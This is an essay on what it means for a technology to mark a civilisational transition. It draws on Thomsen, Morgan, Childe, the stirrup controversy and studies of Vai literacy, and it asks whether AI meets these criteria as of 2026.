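# Technologies as Markers of Civilisational Transitions: The Criteria and Whether AI Meets Them

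## What it means to say that a technology marks a transition

Historians and archaeologists often divide the human past by its technologies. The Stone, Bronze and Iron Ages are named after the materials of tools, and the Industrial Revolution is associated with the steam engine. These labels reflect the idea of a civilisational transition, a lasting change in how large human societies feed, organise, govern and understand themselves, on the scale of the change to farming or to industry. Some people expect artificial intelligence (AI) to bring another. At the World Economic Forum in Davos in January 2020, Sundar Pichai, the chief executive of Google and its parent company Alphabet, said that AI is "more profound than fire or electricity", according to Bloomberg's *Google CEO thinks AI will be more a profound change than fire* (2020). Verdict's longer version of the quotation adds "any of the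 other bigger things we have worked on", which also covers farming and writing.

Pichai has made the claim many times. CNN's *Google CEO* (2018) reports that he made it at Davos two years earlier, and Prakash (2023), in *Alphabet CEO Sundar Pichai says that A.I. could be ‘more profound’*, traces it from a town hall event in 2018 to a television interview in April 2023. In the interview he said this was because AI "gets to the essence of what intelligence is" and will one day be far more capable than anything people have seen before. NDTV's *'No Technology Makes Me Dream Bigger Than AI'* reports that in Delhi in February 2026 he called AI the "biggest platform shift of our lifetimes", which is a much smaller claim. The move from desktop computers to smartphones was a platform shift, and someone could agree that AI is a bigger one while rejecting the comparison with fire.

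"Profound" has no unit of measurement, so anyone who wanted to check the larger claim would have to choose what to compare (food, energy, output, institutions, beliefs) and over what period, since fire has affected human life for about a million years and electric power for less than a century and a half. They would also have to decide whether to judge AI on its effects so far or on those its makers expect. In 2020 the remark could only have been a forecast. A criterion is a stated rule that settles these choices, and scholars in several fields have proposed criteria.

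### Civilisation, transition and revolution

"Civilisation" can mean a kind of society, one with cities, a state, full-time specialists and usually writing, or one particular society, such as ancient Egypt. The two meanings are easily confused. The archaeologist V. Gordon Childe used both in *The Urban Revolution* (1950). He described civilisation as the stage that follows "savagery" (living on wild food) and "barbarism" (village farming), labels he took from nineteenth-century scholars. He also wrote of the Egyptian, Sumerian, Indus and Maya civilisations, which differed from one another as much as their temple plans did.

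A civilisational transition is a change in the kind of civilisation. The fall of the western Roman Empire ended a particular civilisation but was not a transition in this sense, because people in its former provinces went on farming and writing. Britain's industrialisation was a transition, even though the country kept the same crown and parliament.

Childe used "revolution" to mean the culmination of a gradual change in economy and social organisation, not a rapid change. This culmination "caused, or was accompanied by" a dramatic rise in population, visible as a bend in the population graph. English population figures show such a bend during the Industrial Revolution. No figures exist for the beginnings of farming and of cities, so he inferred the bends there. His definition does not mention technology, and the phrase "or was accompanied by" leaves open whether the economic and social change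 caused the rise in population.

The definition is less useful today because birth rates have fallen in rich industrial countries. A transition in the twenty-first century might change a great deal else without speeding up population growth.

### Sign, cause or name

Calling a technology a marker can mean that it is a datable sign of a new period, that it is a cause of the period, or only that people later named the period after it. Evidence for one of these claims may not support the others.

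Bronze is most useful as a sign of a transition. Between 1816 and 1825 the Danish museum keeper Christian Jürgensen Thomsen sorted Copenhagen's collection of antiquities into ages of stone, bronze and iron. A material used this way has to survive in the ground, be easy to recognise and come into use at a limited time, but it need not have changed how anyone lived. The case for bronze as a cause of the first cities is weaker. Childe counted metallurgy among the inventions that made Old World farming more productive, but he also noted that in Egypt metal did not replace stone and wood tools for work in the fields. Bronze may have helped cities arise in Mesopotamia, but it was not necessary for cities in general, since the Maya built theirs with no metallurgy, plough, wheel or sailing boat.

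A sign of a transition can be clear and still date it wrongly, as a recent dispute among geologists shows. An official working group had proposed that the Anthropocene, an epoch of planetary change caused by humans, should begin in 1952. The marker was radioactive fallout from hydrogen bomb tests, which left a clear plutonium peak in the mud of Crawford Lake in Ontario. The fallout was a sign of changes such as deforestation and warming rather than their cause, and it dated from about the time when many such changes sped up. In March 2024 the responsible commission rejected the proposal, with 12 of its 18 members voting no. An ecologist who had resigned from the working group explained in The Conversation's *The Anthropocene is not an epoch* that the main reason was the date, which was too recent for a process that farmers had begun thousands of years before. The International Union of Geological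 Sciences upheld the vote, though it expects scientists and the public to keep using the word (IUGS, 2024).

AI easily qualifies as a sign of its period. OpenAI released ChatGPT, the program that made AI chatbots popular, in November 2022. A future historian could probably date documents by whether they mention AI chatbots, but that would not show how much had changed.

It is harder to support a causal claim, which is that without the technology the later changes would have been absent, smaller or later, as research on printing shows. The first European press with movable type began work in Mainz between 1446 and 1450, and by 1500 the price of books had fallen by two-thirds. In *Information Technology and Economic Change*, the economist Jeremiah Dittmar (2011) compared European cities that had a press by 1500 with otherwise similar cities that did not, and found that the printing cities grew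 60% faster over the next century.

Printers might have picked cities that were about to grow anyway, so Dittmar used distance from Mainz to estimate the effect of the press. Few people outside Mainz knew the technique at first, and it spread outwards roughly in circles, so nearer cities tended to get presses earlier. Distance from Mainz had no association with city growth before printing. If it predicts growth afterwards, the press is the likely reason, and Dittmar found a large effect. Presses printed hundreds of textbooks on commercial arithmetic and bookkeeping, which he proposes as a mechanism. The benefit was greatest in ports, where merchants could use the textbooks.

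Yet economists have found no trace of printing in productivity or income per person for whole economies. The two results can both be right. Deaths in early modern towns outnumbered births, so towns grew by drawing in migrants, and a printing city may have grown partly at the expense of its neighbours. A comparison between cities cannot rule that out. *The impact of the printing press in Europe* (2024), a set of Boston University lecture slides, dates movable type in China to around 1000 CE, more than four centuries before Mainz, so the device alone does not fix the date of a transition. There is good evidence that printing made some cities grow, but the claim that it brought about a new stage of civilisation needs a good deal more.

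*The Origins of the Idea of the Industrial Revolution* (Hardy, 2016) traces how the industrial revolution came to be named and associated with steam. In 1789 the journalist William Combe wrote of a "considerable revolution" in British manufactures, but he meant Richard Arkwright's cotton-spinning machine, which ran on water power. Steam became the emblem later. In 1824 the prime minister, Lord Liverpool, and his trade minister, William Huskisson, backed a campaign to put a statue of James Watt, the improver of the steam engine, in Westminster Abbey, an honour no inventor had received before. In 1845 Friedrich Engels began the history of the English working class with the steam engine and the cotton machines, and used the phrase "industrial revolution", which he borrowed from the Continent. Arnold Toynbee's lectures, published in 1884, then set the framework for later scholars.

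Hardy thinks this account is based on real events but is selective. It fits Manchester better than Birmingham, where industry was older, and it leaves out the earlier movement of workers into manufacturing and trade. The economic historian Rondo Cameron (1990), in *La révolution industrielle manquée*, went further and called the term "industrial revolution" a misnomer "without scientific basis", the catchphrase of a naive young reformer. But he was objecting to the name, and Britain did industrialise even if the name is a bad one.

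A popular label does not show that a technology marked a transition either. The story of cotton and steam was useful to the people who spread it. Huskisson presented cotton as the triumph of an industry without trade protection, while factory reformers used the same story to attack conditions in the mills. Pichai may be right about AI, but he runs a company that sells it, which is a reason to give little weight to how widely phrases like "the age of AI" circulate. His claim that AI is profound needs causal evidence, because a technology can be profound only through its effects.

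### The usual candidates

The same few technologies turn up again and again when people draw up such lists.

| Candidate | Usual date | What the date records |
|---|---|---|
| Fire | about 1 million years ago | earliest secure evidence of burning at a human site, in a South African cave |
| Farming | within the last 12,000 years | cultivation of plants and herding of animals |
| Writing | about 5,200 years ago | earliest known scripts |
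| Printing | about 1450 | Gutenberg's press in Mainz |
| Steam | late 18th century | Watt's improved engine |
| Electricity | late 19th century | generation of electric power |
| Computers | 1940s | first electronic digital machines |

The date for fire comes from Max Roser's *Technology over the long run* (Our World in Data, 2023), which puts the whole history of technology on one timeline. Control of fire came about 2.4 million years after the first stone tools. Farming, the wheel and writing came several thousand years apart, and after 1800 the major inventions came within decades of each other. Roser thinks AI could matter more than the rest because intelligence is the main driver of innovation.

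Anyone who says that a technology marks a transition has to specify whether the date given is that of its invention, its spread or its effects. Each date in the table involves this choice. People probably used wildfires long before they could light a fire. The oldest evidence of fire-making is about 415,000 years old and comes from Barnham in Suffolk, where archaeologists found baked earth, cracked flint axes and two pieces of pyrite, a stone that gives sparks and is rare in the area. According to Nature Asia's *Archaeology* (2025), this pushed the date back by some 350,000 years. Steam could equally be dated to the middle of the nineteenth century, when railways and steamships spread. Computers are the hardest case because, as Dittmar notes, economists found no productivity gains from them until the mid-1990s, half a century after the first machines.

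Fire may have altered human bodies and brains through cooking, but it cannot mark a civilisational transition because it came long before there were any large societies to transform. Electricity is therefore the more useful half of Pichai's comparison.

### AI systems in December 2026

The AI systems in question are large neural networks, programs whose behaviour depends on billions of numbers adjusted during training rather than on rules written by a programmer. They first learn to predict the next piece of text in an enormous collection of documents, then practise tasks and are rewarded for good results. More than a billion people use AI, many by typing questions to a chatbot. The systems also work as agents, alone or in large teams, pursuing a goal over many steps by running programs and searching the web. The political scientist Yascha Mounk writes in *The Peculiar Persistence of the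 AI Denialists* that they rival all but the most gifted people at tasks including translation, poetry, coding and medical diagnosis. In mathematics that description now understates their ability, since AI has proved conjectures that had defeated specialists for decades. The strongest public models, from the American companies Anthropic, OpenAI and Google, often finish software jobs that would take a skilled person a day or more, and AI does a growing share of the research used to develop its successors. Methods for making the systems reliably do what their developers intend are still imperfect.

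### Three questions for any criterion

A criterion is worth having only if it gives the right answer in cases that are already clear and some answer in the case that is not. That suggests putting three questions to each one:

1. Does it pick out farming and industry?
2. Does it leave out lesser inventions?
3. Can anyone apply it before the outcome is clear?

Any rule for identifying civilisational transitions should cover farming and industrialisation, because almost everyone who believes in such transitions accepts these two. A rule that works only for single inventions will fail, since farming was a package of crops, animals and habits, and steam was only one part of industrialisation. But it is easy to find some feature that two cases share, and a rule designed to fit both has not predicted anything.

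Lesser inventions therefore provide much of the test for a criterion. In his 2018 speech, Pichai described his family's joy at their first telephone and how it changed their lives. The telephone changed many millions of other lives too, but historians do not divide civilisation into the ages before and after it. A criterion loose enough to include the telephone would also include AI, so it would mean little that AI met it. Printing and electricity are harder cases because scholars disagree about them, and a criterion may reasonably include or exclude them as long as it provides a reason.

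Applying a criterion to AI early raises a problem because a transition is by definition a lasting change, and nobody can yet know whether the changes AI brings will last. The philosopher Arthur Danto described this kind of problem in the 1960s. He imagined an Ideal Chronicler who knows and records every event as it happens. Even this chronicler could not have written in 1618 that the Thirty Years War had begun, because nobody could yet know that the war would last thirty years. The philosopher Daniel Dennett similarly argued that when a population splits, only its later history shows whether the split was the start of a new species.

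The chronicler may also lack the right concept. *What did Danto show?*, a reply to Danto, gives the example of Charles Darwin and the geologist Adam Sedgwick, who spent hours looking for fossils in a Welsh valley in 1831 and missed the marks of glaciers all around them. It argues that none of this is peculiar to history or matters much in practice, because everyone knows that some explanations have to wait, and people develop the concepts they lack by studying the present. That seems right for explanation, but people who ask about AI in 2026 mostly want a forecast, because they have decisions to make and cannot wait.

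Industrial Britain shows how long the delay can be. Observers saw the rise of the cotton mills in the 1780s, but the wars with France followed, and a slump after the peace of 1815 seemed to confirm fears that the boom had been a product of wartime. According to Hardy, people could not look back over fifty years and call the change lasting until the recovery of the early 1820s. If a criterion requires proof of permanence, people could not have used it to identify the transition in 1789, and they cannot use it to firmly identify one for AI now. They can get an early answer from a criterion based on current measurements, such as how widely a technology has spread or how fast output is growing, but they risk mistaking a boom for a transition.

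## Tools, farming, cities and writing as dividing lines

Between the 1820s and 1950, archaeologists and anthropologists drew up the earliest criteria for dividing the human past into periods. Most of the periods they studied left no written records, so they looked for things that survive in the ground or that a traveller could observe in a living society. They began with the material of tools, then considered how people got their food, and finally how people organised cities.

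### Thomsen's three ages

Rowley-Conwy's *The Three Age System in English* quotes the Danish scholar Rasmus Nyerup, who wrote in 1806 that everything from the heathen period hung before him "as if in a thick fog". Nyerup could not tell whether an object was a few years or a thousand years older than Christianity. The idea that people had used stone first, then copper or bronze, then iron was already familiar. Christian Thomsen contributed evidence for it from a large collection.

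Pharao Hansen's *Early Scandinavian archeology* describes how Thomsen distinguished the periods. He looked for objects buried at the same time, such as the contents of a single grave. If two kinds of object kept turning up together, people had probably used them in the same period. If they never did, the periods probably differed. Bronze weapons did not turn up with iron objects, and silver turned up only with iron. The kinds of grave also differed, with stone tools in stone-chamber tombs, bronze weapons in smaller stone-lined graves, and iron in chambers under earth mounds.

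This sorts objects into groups but does not show which group came first. Thomsen argued for the order partly from the price of iron. In August 1827 he gave a tour of the museum to Frances Williams Wynn, a Welsh traveller whose diary Rowley-Conwy published in *C. J. Thomsen's Museum and the Three Age System*. She saw a copper axe with about half an inch of iron added as an edge. Nobody would use iron so sparingly once it was common, so the axe came from a time when copper was familiar and iron was new.

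Thomsen's detractors asked why he had no "glass age". He could answer that glass beads occurred in all three periods and glass bowls only in the Iron Age. Archaeologists could therefore use glass bowls to date a find, but not the mere presence of glass.

Historians disagree about how much Thomsen relied on finds from the same grave. Eskildsen (2019), in *Christian Jürgensen Thomsen (1788–1865)*, points out that Thomsen's main essay, written in 1836, rarely mentions which objects were found together. But Thomsen had complained in an 1821 letter that scholars neglected this information, and Rowley-Conwy found that he kept the essay simple because he thought he was writing for country people. The essay therefore probably understates how much he relied on such finds.

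The three ages gave an order but no lengths of time. The naturalist Japetus Steenstrup estimated some from Danish peat bogs, where he found layers of aspen, pine, oak and alder that were older than today's beech forests. He thought each kind of forest took about 2,000 years to rise and give way to the next. Stone tools eventually turned up as far down as the pine layer, which implied that people had lived in Denmark for far longer than the 3,000 years the zoologist Sven Nilsson had estimated in 1835.

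The system fails as a way of finding civilisational transitions, however, because it misses farming. The adoption of farming was the largest change in Danish prehistory, but it happened while people still used stone for their cutting tools. Around 1850 Thomsen's younger colleague Jens Jacob Worsaae noticed that some Stone Age Danes had left enormous heaps of oyster shells and kept no animals except dogs, while others had farmed, raised livestock and built stone tombs, so he proposed dividing the Stone Age in two.

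The sequence of stone, bronze and iron is also not universal. Peoples south of the Sahara generally went straight from stone to iron, according to New World Encyclopedia's *Christian Jürgensen Thomsen*, so bronze cannot be a stage that every society must pass through. Thomsen's own claims were more modest. In *Cursory View of the Monuments and Antiquities of the North*, the 1848 English version of his essay, he presents objects as indirect sources that give a clearer idea of religion and daily life but may never provide a list of kings. Eskildsen thinks the three ages are mainly a history of craftsmanship, shaped by what a museum curator was able to study. He adds that Thomsen attached no racial meaning to them, although many contemporaries took them as scientific support for racist and colonial theories.

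### Morgan's ladder

In *Ancient Society* (1877), the American anthropologist Lewis Henry Morgan wanted to define stages of society rather than of tools. He accepted the Danish ages of stone, bronze and iron for classifying objects but argued that they overlap, since people kept using stone long after they had bronze and iron. He thought the successive ways of getting food would make the best dividing lines, but too little was known about them, so he chose inventions as provisional tests.

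| Stage | What opens it |
|---|---|
| Lower savagery | the beginning of the human race |
| Middle savagery | fishing and the use of fire |
| Upper savagery | the bow and arrow |
| Lower barbarism | pottery |
| Middle barbarism | domestic animals in the Old World; irrigated crops and building in adobe brick and stone in the Americas |
| Upper barbarism | iron smelting |
| Civilisation | a phonetic alphabet and literary records |

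Pottery looks like an odd choice beside iron and writing. Morgan defended it by arguing that people who make pots usually live in villages and have already mastered simpler arts such as basket-making. He admitted that the line was "necessarily arbitrary".

A society's rank depends heavily on which marker is used. Most Polynesians had neither pottery nor, in general, the bow, so Morgan put them in middle savagery with the Australians. Childe later classified societies by how they got their food and, because Polynesians were gardeners, put them a whole stage higher, among the barbarians.

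Morgan placed the peoples of Mexico and Peru in middle barbarism because they did not smelt iron, which put the Aztec and Inca empires below the Germanic tribes of Julius Caesar's time. Yet he listed paved roads, reservoirs, suspension bridges and an organised priesthood among the achievements of the middle stage. The Aztecs and Incas had built large states without iron smelting, which he called the greatest of the inventions leading to the next stage. Their homelands had few large animals suitable for domestication, so he accepted irrigated maize as an equivalent for livestock, but he made no similar allowance for iron.

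In other cases Morgan set the rule aside and relied more on his judgement of a society than on its inventions. The ancient Britons had iron, but he kept them in middle barbarism because he thought they had got it from more advanced neighbours while their institutions lagged behind. He also counted hieroglyphs carved on stone as writing, which should have made the Maya civilised, yet he ranked Central America below civilisation, with Mexico and Peru.

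That judgement was partly racial. Morgan wrote that Native Americans had "inferior mental endowments" and that the "Aryan family" had come to carry human progress alone. Even without those beliefs, his list of inventions assumes that all peoples pass through the same stages in the same order, and the American states are strong evidence against that assumption.

### Childe's two revolutions

V. Gordon Childe kept the names of Morgan's three main stages but changed what separated them. In *Man Makes Himself*, first published in 1936, Childe (1966) describes a Neolithic Revolution in which people gained control of their food supply by growing plants and breeding animals. According to an essay in Age of Revolutions (2020), he modelled it on the Industrial Revolution, drawing a direct parallel between the two.

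Hunters and gatherers depend on the game and wild plants in their territory, and hunting harder eventually leaves them less to hunt. Farmers who need more food can sow more seed, and extra children soon help by weeding and scaring birds, so population should rise. Childe put the normal density of hunters and gatherers in North America at no more than one person per ten square miles, while farmers on Pacific islands reached thirty or more per square mile.

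Childe's evidence that population rose was indirect. He noted that skeletons from the New Stone Age in Europe outnumber those from the Old Stone Age by several hundred to one, although the New Stone Age was less than a hundredth as long. Skeleton counts also depend on burial customs and on how well bones survive, so the ratio exaggerates the rise. The sudden appearance of farming villages around the Fayum lake in Egypt, where earlier people had left only scattered tools, is better evidence.

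Childe also warned against confusing farming with settling down. Fishing peoples on Canada's Pacific coast lived in permanent villages of substantial wooden houses, while many farmers cleared a patch of forest, exhausted the soil and moved on. His criterion was control of food, which permanent houses did not reliably indicate.

His second revolution produced the first cities. Wide Urban World's *The Urban Revolution now online* (2013), a blog post by the archaeologist Michael E. Smith, points out that Childe did not use "Urban Revolution" to mean the origin of cities as such, but as a label for a wider transition from smaller-scale societies. Childe listed ten traits that separated the earliest cities from any village:

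1. Settlements of unprecedented size and density. Cities in Sumer, in southern Mesopotamia, had between 7,000 and 20,000 people.
2. Full-time craftsmen, transport workers, merchants, officials and priests, who did not produce their own food.
3. A tithe or tax by which each farmer handed a small surplus to a god or a divine king.
4. Monumental public buildings.
5. A ruling class exempt from manual work.
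6. Systems of recording, meaning writing and numerals.
7. Exact sciences such as arithmetic, geometry and astronomy, with a calendar.
8. Sophisticated styles of art, the work of full-time artists.
9. Regular long-distance trade in raw materials.
10. A state that people belonged to because they lived there, not because of kinship.

Almost everything on the list depends on surplus food. A Neolithic village usually had 200 to 400 people. Without carts or roads, they had to live within walking distance of their fields, and when the population grew, some left to found another village. The village could not feed anyone who did not help get food. Even the expert flint-workers of the Ona, a hunting people in Tierra del Fuego, spent most of their time hunting.

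About 5,000 years ago, irrigation in the valleys of the Nile, the Tigris and Euphrates, and the Indus raised the surplus, and boats and pack animals let people collect the food in a few places. The tax (trait 3) turned many tiny surpluses into a large store, which rulers and priests could use to feed builders, artists and craftsmen and to pay for imported metal and timber. To manage the store, temple officials in Sumer needed accounts that their colleagues and successors could read, and Childe thought that this was why they invented writing. Arithmetic and the calendar followed. Craftsmen who had travelled from village to village for work gained a place in the city and the protection of its state.

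In Childe's account, writing is a product of the transition and a convenient sign of it. Whether it then changed how people think is a separate question. Writing is also nearly the only technology on his list. He left out metallurgy, the plough and the other inventions that helped Old World farmers, because the Maya had built cities without them. This let the definition cover more societies, but he wrote that including the Maya left it "substantially reduced and impoverished".

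### Empires without writing, monuments without farms

Childe built his list by comparing Egypt, Mesopotamia, the Indus valley and the Maya, all of which had scripts. He did not include the Andes, where the Inca empire of the early sixteenth century stretched some 4,000 kilometres and ruled millions of people without a script of the kind used in those four regions. Inca officials kept census and tribute records on khipus, bundles of cords in which the type and position of each knot stood for a number.

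The khipu is a problem for anyone who makes writing the test of civilisation, but it fits Childe's explanation rather well. The Inca state, like a Sumerian temple, had a great deal of revenue to keep track of, and it did so with knotted strings. Such states seem to need some way of keeping records, but not necessarily writing.

Even that may be too strong. *Criteria of Complexity in Evolution* (Kradin, 2013) tested several of the traits on an atlas of 289 prehistoric societies. Some archaeologists treat three levels of authority above the local community as the sign of a state, and 57 of the societies had three or more. Of these, 21 had true writing, 2 had records of another kind, and 34 had no records at all. An archaeologist who used writing to find such societies would miss almost two-thirds of them.

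Every society in the atlas with true writing also had at least three levels of authority, three or more social classes and a settlement of 400 people or more. Kradin concludes that writing was the threshold of civilisation, but his figures support only the weaker claim that early writing is good evidence of a complex society. We can infer very little from its absence. He also finds metalwork in every society with writing, which is hard to reconcile with Childe's description of the Maya.

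Even the weaker claim does not hold for more recent societies. Kradin's second sample covers 186 societies known mainly from historical and ethnographic accounts. He found no trait that every complex society in it had, and four societies had writing but no social classes beyond hereditary slavery. His explanation is that many simple societies had by then acquired techniques from states and colonial powers. The nomadic Turks and Mongols had scripts, although no nomads in the prehistoric sample did.

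At Göbekli Tepe, a hilltop site in south-eastern Turkey, monumental building came before both farmers and rulers. From about 9500 BCE, people there put up carved stone pillars, some more than five metres tall, in large enclosures. They ate wild animals and plants, and domesticated crops became established in the region only later. This raises a different difficulty, because Childe included monumental building among his ten traits and took it as a symbol of surplus that farmers had produced and rulers had gathered.

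The builders must still have had surplus food to support the work, but it was a mistake to assume that only farming could provide it. Childe had come close to seeing this when he described the hunters of Ice Age France, whose abundant game gave them leisure for art, and cautioned readers against underrating what people could achieve on wild food.

But Göbekli Tepe was not a city, and his claim that farming came before cities has held up. The urban writer Jane Jacobs proposed the reverse. Smith, Ur and Feinman reviewed the evidence from the Near East, China and Mesoamerica in *Jane Jacobs’ ‘Cities First’ Model and Archaeological Reality*, and found that farming came first in all three.

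### Was farming a threshold?

Farming can mark a transition only if we can date its beginning, and the plant evidence supports more than one date. The ears of wild wheat and barley break apart when ripe and scatter their seed. In the domesticated forms, the ear stays whole until someone threshes it, so the plant relies on people to sow it. Archaeologists can trace this change in charred remains because a wild ear leaves a clean scar where it breaks, while a threshed ear leaves a torn one.

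Experiments with wild wheat suggested that early farmers could have produced the domesticated form within two centuries, and perhaps in a few decades, but remains from south-west Asia show that it took about 3,000 years. Throughout that time, people sowed and harvested cereals that were still partly wild, often while also hunting and gathering.

In *The Dawn of Everything* (2021), the anthropologist David Graeber and the archaeologist David Wengrow argued that farming developed too slowly and unevenly to count as an agricultural revolution, and that adopting it did not make inequality and the state inevitable. Many groups grew some of their food for centuries without depending on farming. People in Britain adopted cereals but largely abandoned them around 3300 BCE and went back to gathering hazelnuts, though they kept their cattle and pigs. Graeber and Wengrow made a similar argument about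 cities. Thousands of people lived in large planned settlements in Ukraine around 4000 BCE, and excavators have found no palaces or central storehouses there.

Critics of *The Dawn of Everything* did not defend a sudden revolution. In *Stop Making Sense* (2022), the historian Ian Morris, who also writes large-scale histories, said the book might become the most influential work on the past since Yuval Noah Harari's *Sapiens*. But he was unconvinced by the claim that evolutionary accounts of human history ignore movement into and out of farming, according to The Anarchist Library's review of the book, also titled *The Dawn of Everything*. Smith's *Early Cities in The Dawn of Everything* (2022) is subtitled "Shoddy Scholarship in Support of Pedestrian Conclusions", which suggests that he thought the conclusions unremarkable rather than wrong.

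The most important objection here comes from the historian Walter Scheidel. In *Resetting History's Dial?* (2022), he praises the book's global reach and its attention to what happened before writing, but thinks it gives ideas too much weight in explaining history and so cannot account for the broad direction of human development. Defenders reply that the book does take material conditions seriously, including the pressure that societies put on their neighbours. Either way, the many exceptions do not explain the long-term trend Scheidel points to. People could take up farming and drop it again for thousands of years, yet nearly everyone eventually came to live on farmed food, in societies far larger than any that hunters and gatherers had formed.

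The slow start of farming weakens Childe's account less than it might seem to, because he called the steps gradual and used "revolution" for the point they led to. It does mean that the transition has no single date. The first sowing, the domesticated plant and full dependence on crops are different events, and in south-west Asia the first two were about 3,000 years apart. Graeber and Wengrow are right that none of these was a point of no return, but this does not show that the whole change was minor.

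### The trace AI will leave

AI will leave hardware in the ground as well as mentions in documents, and a future archaeologist could probably use the hardware to date deposits from the 2020s, much as Thomsen dated graves. AI systems run in data centres, large buildings full of specialised chips, and manufacturers produce each chip design for only a few years. A dump containing one of these designs would also contain phones and batteries from about the same time. Once archaeologists had worked out the order in which the designs were made, they could date anything found with the chips.

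Glass bowls are just as good a sign of the Danish Iron Age, yet nobody supposes they transformed Danish life. A large change can also leave no such trace. Farming reached Denmark without changing the material of cutting tools, and an AI system's model is a set of stored numbers, which would probably not survive burial.

A ladder like Morgan's would help even less. Kradin's results suggest that a technology is informative about a society mainly while few other societies can borrow it. AI spread across the world within a few years and is now used in rich and poor countries, under every sort of government. A ladder with AI as its top rung would rank societies largely by their access to a few companies' products.

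Childe's approach is more promising because he asked what writing was for. Where early writing existed, a temple or palace relied on it, and that institution had changed how most people lived. The same case for AI would require an institution that could not run without it and that had reorganised a large society. In December 2026 the nearest candidates are the AI companies, which rely on AI for a growing share of their research. But they are still companies, with employees and investors, and they operate under the laws of ordinary states. AI may yet support institutions as new as the Sumerian temple was, but so far people have mostly used it in existing ones.

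## Do technologies cause the transitions they mark?

Childe thought the needs of the first cities produced writing. Other scholars have argued the reverse, that a device comes first and society rearranges itself around it. Their best-known example is the stirrup.

### The stirrup and the knight

In *Medieval Technology and Social Change* (1962), the historian Lynn White argued that the stirrup brought about feudalism in western Europe. Historians then used "feudalism" for a system in which lords granted land to warriors in return for loyalty and military service, usually on horseback. Many of them thought it began around the eighth century among the Franks, who ruled much of what is now France and Germany.

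White started from an older theory. In the nineteenth century Heinrich Brunner had argued that the Frankish ruler Charles Martel seized church lands to pay for cavalry, because he had to fight Muslim armies from Spain. White accepted most of this but doubted that the Muslim threat was serious enough to explain such a risky step. He looked for another motive in the archaeological record, and his argument ran as follows:

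1. The stirrup reached the Franks in the early eighth century, and Martel saw what it could do in war.
2. Saddles already supported a rider in front and behind. Stirrups also supported him at the sides, so he could hold a lance under his arm and strike with the full weight of the moving horse. This is mounted shock combat.
3. Frankish weapons changed to suit. The throwing axe gave way to the longsword and to a spear with a crossbar, which, as Lienhard explains, stopped the weapon from going right through the victim and getting stuck.
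4. Horses, armour and training cost more than an ordinary farmer could afford, so Martel gave men land on condition that they fought on horseback.
5. These men became a landed warrior aristocracy, and Martel's successors spread the system over much of Europe.

Peter Sawyer and Rodney Hilton replied to White in 1963 in "Technical Determinism". According to Hemming's *The Great Stirrup Controversy*, Sawyer wrote the part on the stirrup and Hilton dealt with White's separate claims about the plough. Sawyer's most serious objection was that the stirrup "made new methods possible, not inevitable", so its arrival could not explain why the Franks adopted them. The same objection applies to the step from costly horsemen to grants of land, since a ruler can also pay soldiers from taxes. White's argument would have these gaps even if all his dates were right.

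Bernard Bachrach and D. A. Bullough published the first detailed rebuttals of White's argument in 1970, and historians have since found problems with almost every step of it.

The date is probably wrong. At the battle of Poitiers in 732, Martel's army fought on foot, and pictures suggest that western Europeans did not use stirrups until at least a century after the supposed change.

The mechanical argument is also doubtful. Peter Connolly rebuilt a Roman saddle from archaeological finds, and the historian Ann Hyland tried it on her own horse. Its four horns held her firmly, which showed that a rider could thrust with a heavy lance without stirrups. In 2016 Alan Williams, David Edge and Tobias Capwell measured the force of lance blows and found that stirrups added less than 30%. By the fifteenth century, better saddles and lance rests had doubled the energy of the blow, but nobody credits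 them with creating a new form of society.

Riders were also slow to adopt the new way of fighting. The Bayeux Tapestry, made around 1080, shows Norman horsemen who have stirrups but still throw their lances or stab overhand. Mounted shock combat became common only in the twelfth century, about four hundred years after Martel.

The strongest evidence against the claim that the stirrup caused feudalism comes from other societies. *The Stirrup Controversy* (Sloan, 1994) points out that the Goths and Byzantines had effective heavy cavalry without stirrups, and that armies outside France later used stirrups without feudalism. In the late seventh century, for example, a Muslim governor in Khurasan, in central Asia and eastern Iran, made his troops adopt iron stirrups. The Anglo-Saxons also knew about stirrups, but fought the Normans on foot at Hastings.

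The order of events may even have been reversed. Sloan notes that a ruler who relied on a small band of strong men would naturally give them the best weapons. Viking and Magyar raids also gave local lords a reason to keep mounted men nearby. The military historian Stephen Morillo argues that weak governments could not train good infantry, while nobles who already owned horses could train their sons to ride and fight. He sees a parallel in medieval Japan.

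A modest version of White's thesis survives. Stirrups made mounted warriors somewhat more effective, which probably helped an aristocracy whose power had other sources. White wrote that a new device "merely opens a door, it does not compel one to enter". MIT OpenCourseWare's *Student Book Review* (2016) agrees with the historian Alex Roland that White's critics overlooked such qualifications. That is fair, but White also wrote that few inventions had "so catalytic an influence on history", and he needed this stronger claim to explain why Martel acted when he did. His use of archaeology to study people who left few written records has held up better than his conclusion about stirrups.

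### Reading without school

In *The Consequences of Literacy* (1963), Jack Goody and Ian Watt made the more ambitious claim that writing changes how people think. A reader can put two written statements side by side and notice that they conflict, which is much harder with speech. Goody and Watt thought alphabetic writing had helped the ancient Greeks develop logic and critical history.

Psychologists looked for similar effects in individuals. Patricia Greenfield asked Wolof children in Senegal to sort pictures or objects into groups. Those who went to school were more likely to switch from sorting by colour to sorting by shape or use, and could more easily explain their choices. She credited written language with promoting this kind of abstract thought. But these children had also learned many other things at school, including how to treat a problem as an example of a general type, and any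 of these might have made the difference.

The psychologists could separate the effects of literacy from those of schooling by studying the Vai, a people of north-western Liberia. The Vai had invented a script for their own language about 150 years earlier, with a character for each syllable. Between 20% and 25% of Vai men could read it, and they had learned it without attending school, having professional teachers or mastering a body of book learning. A man who knew only this script therefore differed from his unlettered neighbours mainly in being able to read and write. If literacy alone produced abstract thought, he should have done better than them on the psychologists' tests.

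Sylvia Scribner and Michael Cole did fieldwork in Liberia from 1973 to 1978 and published part of it as a book in 1981 (Spinuzzi, 2018, *Reading :: The Psychology of Literacy*). Their earlier article, *Literacy without Schooling* (1978), describes three stages of the research.

They first gave questionnaires and tests to more than 700 adults, including sorting and reasoning tasks like those earlier researchers used. People with more years of school did better. Men who could read only the Vai script did no better than people who could not read at all. Men who chose to learn the script may have been unusually able to begin with, but that would have exaggerated the effect of literacy, so it cannot explain the lack of one.

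The second stage tested whether reading helps people analyse language. Vai readers were slightly better at some tasks, such as explaining what was wrong with an ungrammatical sentence. But people who did well on one of these tasks were not especially likely to do well on another, so there was no sign of a general skill.

Scribner and Cole then started instead from how the Vai used writing, mostly to send letters and keep records, such as lists of funeral gifts. A letter has to make sense to someone who is not there. The researchers taught people a simple board game and asked them to explain it to someone who had never seen it, first face to face and then in a dictated letter. Vai readers gave far more information in both cases, and they usually began, as a good Vai letter does, by saying what the message was about.

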